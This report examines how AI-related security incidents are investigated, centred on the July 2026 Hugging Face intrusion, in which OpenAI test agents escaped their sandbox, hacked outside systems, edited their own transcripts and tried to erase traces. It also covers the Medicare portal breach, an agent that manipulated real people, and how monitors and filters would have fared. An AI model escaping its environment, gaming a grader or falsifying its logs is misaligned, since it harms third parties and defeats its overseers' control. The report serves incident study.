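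Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, built AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 scenarios. They staged 25 on their own Windows and Linux machines and took the other 26 from a public dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The models' four tasks were to decide whether an alert was real and to find signs of an attacker keeping access to a machine, moving to another machine or stealing data.

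The table gives results on the DARPA logs for two of the five models. For alerts, a false report is a harmless block of log lines that the model flagged, out of 145.

| Task | Attacks to find | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false reports | Gemini 2.5 Pro: found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alerts | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 116 |
| Keeping access | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 34 |
| Moving to another machine | 19 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 33 |
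| Stealing data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

GPT-5 was best at detecting data theft. It found both thefts and made no false reports, though two thefts are a very small sample. Every model had difficulty detecting movement between machines. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, finding 7 of the 19 movements, but it also made 30 false reports. No model led on every task, and small models often did as well as large ones.

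Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on alerts is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless activity. Anand and colleagues split each log into blocks and counted an attack as found if the model flagged any block from it. The five attack logs had three to seven blocks each, and the model flagged 80% of the harmless blocks. A program that flagged 80% of blocks at random would also find all five attacks about 99% of the time.

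Suspicious names were the most common source of error. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false reports that at least four of the five models had made, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. One example was a scheduled task called "clear_logs", in activity that DARPA had labelled harmless. The sequence of events contributed to 17 of the 19. Most of the other false reports, 350 in all, came from only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree might remove many false reports, but it could also miss attacks that only one model detects.

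Better instructions also raised GPT-5 mini's score on the task of finding how an attacker kept access from 0.12 to 0.58 (1 is perfect), mostly by reducing false reports. But the researchers had improved the instructions by studying errors on some of the benchmark's own scenarios, so the gain on unfamiliar logs could be smaller.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 malware infections, with 129 questions and nearly 95,000 log entries. The researchers used prepared queries to extract likely evidence from the logs, such as intrusion alerts, sign-ins and downloads, and summarised it before giving it to a model. Software chose the seven most relevant summaries for each question. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the expected answers, DeepSeek V3 found 89%, and Llama 3.1, which ran on local hardware, found 81%.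 Four OpenAI models found between 64% and 69%.

One infection shows why the choice of records mattered. The intrusion alerts contained the infected computer's network address but not the user's name. The sign-in records linked that address to a user, and the web records linked it to a malicious download. Like the binding for "in-3", the shared address let the model connect three records that separately established little.

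Cadet and colleagues repeated that case with less evidence. An analyst using only the intrusion alerts could recover only 40% of the answers, because the alerts didn't include the user's name or the source of the infection. When the researchers gave the models raw logs, only 158 of the 3,694 entries fit in Claude's input. Claude found 50% of the answers and missed the attacker's servers, which appeared later in the log.

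The same method worked well on a staged attack on a company network. Claude and DeepSeek each identified 25 of its 26 steps, and the weakest model identified 12. None of the models reported a step that had not happened. However, the researchers had developed their queries for these types of attack and checked them against known attack data, so someone investigating a new type of attack might not have the right query.

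Cadet and colleagues sort the missed answers into three groups:

- **The query did not extract the evidence.** One query returned only the ten most frequent results and dropped an attacker's server that ranked eleventh.
- **The evidence did not reach the model.** In one case, raising the number of summaries from three to seven increased Claude's score from 50% to 100%.
- **The model misread the evidence.** GPT-4 gave the name of a computer account when the question asked for a person's.

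The first two errors would affect even a perfect reader, and investigators can fix them only if they still have the original logs. A team that kept only the summaries could not go back and look for the eleventh server.

The malware scores mainly measure how many expected answers a model found, so they are a poor measure of wrong answers. GPT-5.2, for instance, listed known Microsoft addresses among the suspected attack servers, which would have wasted a human analyst's time. Giving logs to a model also creates a security risk because log text can contain instructions aimed at an AI analyst, so investigators must treat it as untrusted.

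### What laboratory conditions leave out

Scale is the most obvious difference from a real investigation. In most of the DARPA attack scenarios, the researchers gave the models 20 seconds of one computer's activity, chosen because they knew the attack occurred then. A real investigator may have to search months of logs from thousands of computers.

False reports then become a much bigger problem. In the task of finding movement between machines, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 33 false reports on logs covering about 500 seconds in total. At that rate, a single computer's logs would lead to about 5,700 false reports a day. The true figure might be lower, since the researchers picked some of the harmless logs because another detector had wrongly flagged them, but even a tenth as many would overwhelm most security teams.

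Companies also cannot keep everything a laboratory records. One three-minute scenario on a Windows machine produced nearly 1.8 million raw log lines. At that rate, one computer would produce more than 25 billion lines in a month, so a company would have to record less or delete sooner.

In a real investigation, some systems may have kept no records, or the links between them may have broken. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a ticketing system that strips an agent's output of the details of the run that produced it. The paper reports experiments in which researchers partly recovered what an agent did and who was responsible after the usual logs had failed. Investigators with incomplete records may therefore still learn something useful.

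*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) gives each case a weighted score for how much of the evidence about a decision an investigator can fill in. Three public incidents involving the coding agents Claude Code, Replit and Cursor scored 57.1%, while comparable invented scenarios averaged 71.1%. One reason is that the invented cases always included a record of what the agent had permission to do, and the real ones did not. Three incidents are too few to measure the gap reliably, and the companies may have held more evidence than appeared in the public accounts the paper used.

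Laboratory studies also have the advantage of examining evidence soon after it is created. Murtuza captured memory while the chats were running and searched for prompts that were only one session old. None of these experiments tested what remained after a month, although many of the records AI providers keep last no longer than that. The command history that preserved llama.cpp's prompts is often limited in size, so ordinary computer use could delete the relevant lines before anyone looked.

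The researchers also had every record they needed without having to ask anyone. Murtuza assumes an investigator with legal permission to copy the whole disk and memory. In the simulated bank, the researchers ran the agents and saved the complete exchanges with the models. A ShadowLeak victim would have had to ask OpenAI for the equivalent records, and OpenAI might have refused, taken too long or supplied only some of them. If a provider supplied the tool calls but not the table linking labels to inputs, the victim, like Sonnet without the links, might guess which email the agent had cited but couldn't prove it.

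## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in three sets of records

In this case AI agents were the attackers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Like a ShadowLeak victim, Hugging Face could see only part of what had happened, because OpenAI held the agents' transcripts.

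The campaign left three sets of records. OpenAI had the transcripts and the alerts from its own network. Hugging Face had records of the activity on its servers. The third set was logs of what the agents did in a code sandbox, an isolated machine for running programs, which they took over and used as a base. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set up the sandbox.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that agents given such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,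 reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine its records on its premises for six days.

### What each party noticed, and when

The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later reconstruction.

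| Date (UTC) | Record | What it showed | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | OpenAI: an internal team's observation | An agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI: security monitoring tool | A port sweep (a scan for machines that accept connections) in the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
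| 5 July | OpenAI: outage alert | The server that supplied agents with software packages had failed, and it had an unauthorised user | OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | Code sandbox: the agents' logs | About 17,600 actions | Hugging Face had apparently recovered most of them by 16 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face: correlated anomalies | Several unusual signals that together suggested a break-in | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
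| 16 July | Hugging Face: public disclosure | An autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI: security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server | OpenAI traced them to ExploitGym and stopped the runs, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies' findings | Matching credentials, a hostname and an external account | The companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident |

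The attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend. The company's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The dates and this change suggest that nobody responded to the weekend's signals until Monday, though Hugging Face does not say so. By then most of the agents had stopped. According to Wijk and colleagues, a large share of them ended at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, and the reviewers could not determine why.

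OpenAI reports no alert between 8 and 13 July, when its agents were reaching the internet and attacking another company. The 19 July alert was about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped for good on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

### Why the early signals led nowhere

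The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the port sweep. They also found that agents in the test were exchanging messages and using the package server to get into the network. But a hacking test is likely to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the port sweep alone was weak evidence that the agents had gone beyond their task. The location of the scans was better evidence, because the package server and the network around it were not part of any task.

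One team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but on 5 and 6 July the people in charge of incident response did not know about them or what they meant. They saw that a server had an unauthorised administrator and treated this as a software flaw. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw.

Many of the agents still had tasks they could not do, which was their reason for looking for a way out. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and within twelve hours it had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents had internet access again.

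All of these signals met the first three of the four conditions for finding an exploit. The activity had effects, OpenAI's systems recorded them, and staff could still examine the records. The failure was in the fourth condition, recognising what the records meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that would have stopped the 27 June run, because the port sweep was real.

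### What the sandbox's logs added

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's technical timeline. In a passage that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company writes that it recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on the sandbox.

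noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a post on a company blog, gives the number of actions for each day.

| Day | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The total is 17,613 actions, the same figure as in the animated replay that Hugging Face published with its timeline. OpenAI dates the first extraction of data from a Hugging Face production server to 04:38 on 11 July. More than a quarter of the actions therefore took place in the two days before that, when the agents were mostly working on other people's machines. The logs from Hugging Face's own servers might have recorded some misuse of customers' accounts on 10 July, but little else. Without the sandbox records, Hugging Face's timeline would probably have begun about two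 days later and left out most of the preparation.

Victims rarely get to read logs from the systems an attacker operates from, but in this intrusion those systems belonged to a third party that was also a victim.

The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). In the same article, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems used an option that only simulates the result. An investigator who searched the log for the names of destructive commands without checking for that option would have reported destruction that never happened.

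The logs may also be incomplete. Hugging Face counts only the actions it was able to recover, and OpenAI describes requests that reached Hugging Face by routes other than the sandbox. The agents had full control of their part of the sandbox, so they could have changed or deleted its records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the public traces that came out in September, reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. Sardianos and colleagues wanted to keep recorders out of agents' reach to avoid this problem. Hugging Face could reduce it by comparing the sandbox's entries with the logs on its own servers, which the agents would have had to alter separately.

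Some of the evidence was public because the agents stored tools and stolen files in open repositories on Hugging Face. A security company's automated monitoring found two of these repositories. The company reports in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that it listed 544 files and retrieved 510. The uploads cover only 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but they fall in the period when the agents were gaining control of more systems.

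The last of these uploads came at 01:38 on 12 July, within minutes of when many agents stopped, according to Wijk and colleagues. The security company worked from public files, and the reviewers worked from OpenAI's transcripts. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a useful check on both sets of times, especially the reviewers', which they had to reconstruct.

### Different records, different attackers

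The next table sets out what each record could show. Parts of it are inferred from where the record was.

| Record | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's transcripts and server records | Each agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages | Events inside Hugging Face, except for what came back to the agents |
| The sandbox's logs | Commands the agents ran from there | The agents' reasoning, and actions that took another route |
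| Hugging Face's server logs | Which systems, data and credentials the attackers reached | Preparation elsewhere, the model and the motive |
| The two public repositories | The agents' tools and some of the stolen files | Nearly everything outside a single evening |

Because of these differences, the records disagree even on the number of attackers. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent" that ran on a combination of OpenAI models. OpenAI's transcripts show hundreds of agents that divided up the work. From outside, a large group of agents that shared tools and credentials could easily look like one very active attacker.

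The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw.

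The reviewers' explanation is more convincing because an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. The reviewers could also read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence of cause, as Ezell and colleagues warned, but here it fits what the agents did. The public repositories contained files from an earlier test run, including feedback from the program that had checked it. These files would interest someone studying a scorer, but also someone looking for solutions.

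Findings about what the agents did not do depend even more on the records behind them. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent had stored private data in a public dataset repository on Hugging Face. Whether that counts as tampering depends on whose repository it was. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers Hugging Face's first notice appropriately cautious because the company said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners.

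### How the companies joined their accounts

After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Either way, the two companies were discussing the attack at least three days before either knew that the attacker belonged to OpenAI.

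OpenAI's investigation of the 19 July alert revealed the link. Responders found that agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

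The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had left live credentials in public repositories, where an unrelated intruder could have copied them. The Organization 1 account was also weak evidence, because its password had leaked onto the internet before the agents found it. The hostname was much more specific, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI. Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely.

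On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI does not state when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had it by 17 July and had sent OpenAI a list of the hostnames and accounts in its logs that day, OpenAI could have recognised its own server at once, two days before the agents' further attack on OpenAI's systems.

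### What shared credentials did to attribution

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, so the server's access log would record the same account name for every agent that used that credential. OpenAI does not discuss how much this slowed its investigation, but investigators would have needed another field, such as the network address of the agent's container, or the agents' transcripts to tell which agent had done something. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address.

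It stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads when it rebuilt the server in July. Agents then made some requests anonymously, and the log would not have had even a shared name for those.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, which belonged to ordinary users and were exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face's logs would normally attribute anything done with such a credential to the account's owner. Hundreds of agents could share one account or a single agent could use several, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

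Wijk and colleagues worked around this at OpenAI by matching content. They took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From the results, they estimate that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. In effect, they used the message text to rebuild an identifier binding after the event.

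The reviewers still misunderstood some labels. The name PHASEONE, which appeared in the messages, looked to them like a stage in a shared project. They didn't learn until their third visit to OpenAI that it was what an agent called itself.

### Language models as investigators, and the models that refused

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security signals, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

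Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, using their providers' interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained many real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The company advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an attack.

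The METR and Redwood reviewers ran into the same obstacle when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. OpenAI's filters for hacking content hindered them at first, so OpenAI gave them a version without those filters, which they describe as crucial to their work. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI was involved and had no such arrangement.

Neither investigation could have relied on people alone in the time available. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the reviewers used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit to analyze them. The reviewers had to trust the AI analysts more than they wanted to. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was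 malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The reviewers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its own analysis. In that analysis, the most worrying mistake would be for a model to dismiss real damage as a decoy.

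### What the independent reviewers could not see

OpenAI chose the period that the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript, and none of the agents' messages, from before the package server was rebuilt. OpenAI assured them that this left out no critical step, but with so few early records they could not judge independently how much warning OpenAI had had. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage, and it dates some events on that server as far back as April, so at least some of the earlier evidence survived. OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the full extent of the damage were also outside the reviewers' remit.

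Within the period, the records had gaps:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no time for each action. The reviewers estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- When a container restarted, part of the agent's transcript could disappear. The reviewers think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel they used for messages.
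- OpenAI copied those messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The reviewers consider later tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out.
- For the technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face, they relied on the two companies' timelines.

At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) were also inaccurate, because agents had altered the record of a tool call so that it no longer matched what the agent had run. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests, and more careful alterations would have been harder to spot.

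OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and the reviewers guessed that a grader would read a transcript like theirs. The reviewers' evidence is more specific, since it includes outputs that the recorded command could not have produced. Until OpenAI clears this up, an investigator should check an agent's transcript against a second record, such as the receiving system's log, before treating it as proof of what the agent did.

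OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers state that they took no payment and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on an online copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and argued for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have.

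### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have raised the alarm?

OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections used in its commercial products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI claims that those protections "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". This claim is hypothetical because the protections were not in use, and the evidence for it varies by safeguard.

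OpenAI says its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. That is plausible, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so even a filter that flagged every answer would meet this standard, and it wouldn't distinguish the attack on Hugging Face from the assigned work. The filters might have stopped the agents before they began in a commercial product, but using them in a test of hacking ability would have stopped the test. The experience of Hugging Face and the reviewers also suggests that such filters flag a good deal of legitimate work.

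The second piece of evidence comes from a new OpenAI test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's commercial products. One passage of its report names ChatGPT as the product, and another names Codex, its coding agent. The result helps assess whether the agents would have attacked, but not whether anyone would have detected them.

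The best support comes from "auto-review", a mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied it to transcripts from the actual incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested, how it chose them or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

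The missing false-alarm rate matters because OpenAI runs so many agents. If the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were among a million, flagging 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alerts.

A different system checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. In its boldest claim, OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. There was enough time for this, since the agents were back on the internet about three days before the break-in. But OpenAI describes no test of the claim, and it expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

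Wijk and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards, but having read the transcripts, they think the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An alert on 8 July would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had traced a genuine alert to the right test and let the agents continue.

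## Incidents found late or only partly reconstructed

Hugging Face noticed within days that someone had broken into its systems. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health-insurance scheme Medicare, apparently did not notice when another OpenAI agent got into one of its websites in June 2026. It learned of the intrusion from an email almost 12 weeks later. Finding an exploit depends on four conditions: it has an effect somewhere, the effect is recorded, the record survives, and someone recognises it. Such cases show which of these conditions tend to fail in practice, though the published accounts often fit more than one explanation.

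### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it got into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

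OpenAI found this only because of the Hugging Face intrusion, which led it to search "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August, which may be the same day in American time. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It had taken 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it, 83 in all. (Counting from the American date of 18 June gives 84.)

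OpenAI met the first three conditions but did not meet the fourth until August. The late search worked because OpenAI still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the usual limit for its customers' abuse-monitoring logs, the relevant transcript would have been gone by 19 July.

The failure at Services Australia is much harder to identify. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff opened it about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, and took the portal offline that evening. The test showed that an attack was possible, but the agency needed records from June to find out what the agent had done.

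On 18 September its staff were still reviewing logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. They evidently had some logs, but it is unclear from the timeline whether these went back to June. If the portal kept log entries for 90 days, the relevant ones would have expired on 17 September unless someone had saved them after the email arrived.

The log entries may also have existed all along without looking suspicious. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no sign-in. A request to that address could have looked like any other visitor's. But OpenAI's email says the agent made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file on it, which goes well beyond opening an address the site itself used. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese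 also said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. A log of the full requests and the refusals should therefore have contained suspicious entries for an analyst to find.

Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote on 25 September. The government later ran a rapid review of the incident but published only the 18 recommendations, not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the portal failed to record the intrusion, the agency lost the record, or nobody recognised it.

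At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is plausible but doesn't settle the question, because Kwon was speaking for the company whose agent did it, and the agency's own staff were better placed to know what their logs contained. He was a better witness on the 29-day delay, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone and now thought it better to notify people with partial information.

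### How the first findings changed

In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September, before the log review was finished. Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's list of what the model retrieved from Services Australia includes credentials.

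OpenAI may have found more in the transcripts, or the two statements may use "credentials" differently. Either way, an agency that relied on the email might have left exposed passwords unchanged for more than two weeks. The "no evidence" statement reflected how far OpenAI's search had got by 10 September, and the minister's briefing seems to have added little independent checking.

The account of the other affected sites also changed. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the agents' dealings with three other government bodies as "entirely normal" and says they accessed only public information. But in its apology, OpenAI says that a crime-statistics system in New South Wales returned configuration details and operational logs, and that agents used an exposed access key to query a health agency's reporting system in Victoria.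 OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information was meant to be accessible to outsiders.

Even a perfect transcript is not enough to answer that last question. It can show that an agent used a key and what response it received, but whether this was a breach depends on the agency's access policy. Recognising an exploit, the fourth condition, sometimes requires knowledge that only the victim has, while the transcript is on the AI company's servers.

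### What outsiders could reconstruct

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour attempt by the security company Asymmetric Security to trace the agents using only public data. The team examined activity reported between March and September. They found that agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites and had probed other sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and the Mayo Clinic. As far as they knew, the test sites returned only public data. But some records had been erased or were out of reach, and they concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data.

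Suppose an agent made 50 requests, and investigators can read the results of only 40, all harmless. If the other 10 results were lost at random, the 40 harmless ones would be strong evidence that the agent received little or no sensitive data. Had 5 of the 50 requests returned sensitive data, the chance that all 5 results would be among the missing 10 is about 1 in 8,400.

In this investigation, however, some of the agents' own tactics caused the gaps, so the losses were not random. If the agents used those tactics for the most sensitive requests, all 5 could easily be among the missing 10, and the 40 surviving results would reveal little about them.

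The conclusion is about the limits of the public evidence, and it does not make a theft of sensitive data likely. OpenAI's transcripts or the logs of the websites the agents visited may contain the missing results.

Majid and colleagues found that agents had reached a pre-production copy of the Institute of Health and Welfare's website and obtained data that was probably public. OpenAI reports that attempts to get past the institute's access controls failed, that the downloaded material appears to have been public, and that no system was compromised. The two accounts agree about the data. The main difference is that OpenAI's summary does not mention that agents reached a test system.

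### Breaches during safety tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during testing, after receiving unintended internet access, according to Sibenco. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so at least 91 days passed between the earliest test and the announcement. A legal comparison on Mondaq attributes the incidents to a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a software flaw to get out.

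Those dates do not show who noticed first, which we would need to know to tell which condition failed. If Anthropic discovered the breaches by rereading saved transcripts, its records were adequate but nobody had examined them properly, as at OpenAI. If one of the three organisations raised the alarm, its own logs had recorded the breach and its staff had noticed it. An organisation that first heard in late July and kept logs for 90 days would have had no logs from April left to check.

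Anthropic has given more detail about a later search for Australian cases. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face intrusion. It found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That figure is not the number of test runs behind the July disclosure.

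Orr's result is less reassuring if the search could recognise only some kinds of incident. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models appeared to reason about whether they were in a simulation or the real world. A model that mistook a real company for part of an exercise might never have written about breaking into a real one. A search for stated bad intentions could miss that incident, but a search of the addresses the model contacted might find it.

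The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported an incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given an agent internet access, and the agent invented accounts and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. The agent later edited its public posts to make them look harmless. Several agents also reused credentials that earlier ones had left behind, which makes it harder to establish which agent did what. The institute cannot say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Better log retention might help show which agent used the credentials, but it probably would not show what the agent understood.

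### Confidential emails in Copilot

A Copilot incident in early 2026 involved no attacker. For about four weeks from 21 January, Copilot read and summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential and configured it to ignore. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing Microsoft's advisory, attributes this to a coding error that let in messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault became public on 18 February. Britain's National Health Service was among the affected customers, but Microsoft has not disclosed how many there were.

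VentureBeat writes that no customer's security tools raised an alert. It cannot have checked all of them, but the claim is believable because Copilot did the reading on Microsoft's servers.

The customers' best source was Copilot's audit log. VentureBeat advises them to search it for queries that returned labelled messages during those weeks. A customer could in principle work out from the entries which confidential messages Copilot had read, when, and for which employee, but not what Copilot then told the employee.

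An entry would not necessarily mean that a secret had reached the wrong person. Sent Items and Drafts usually belong to the employee asking Copilot, so in many entries, Copilot may only have summarised people's own messages back to them. An organisation with shared mailboxes would have more reason to worry.

A search that found nothing would be harder to interpret. Only five months earlier, Microsoft had fixed the fault Pistachio reported in this same log, and a customer could not be sure the log had no other gaps. VentureBeat recommends that a company formally document the gap if it cannot reconstruct what Copilot accessed, which is sensible advice for anyone who may later have to answer to a regulator.

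### Records that expire before anyone looks

Brandy Wityak investigates security incidents for the company LevelBlue, including cases where employees used AI tools without approval. In a July 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she says the first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to services such as ChatGPT or Claude. Those records are frequently gone by the time a company calls in her team.

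Some of the companies never had the records they were counting on. Wityak says clients have repeatedly promised her logs, then come back three days later because they couldn't find them or had discovered they didn't store them. Others wrongly believed they were logging certain events. These are failures of both the second and third conditions, and they can look the same to an investigator who finds no records.

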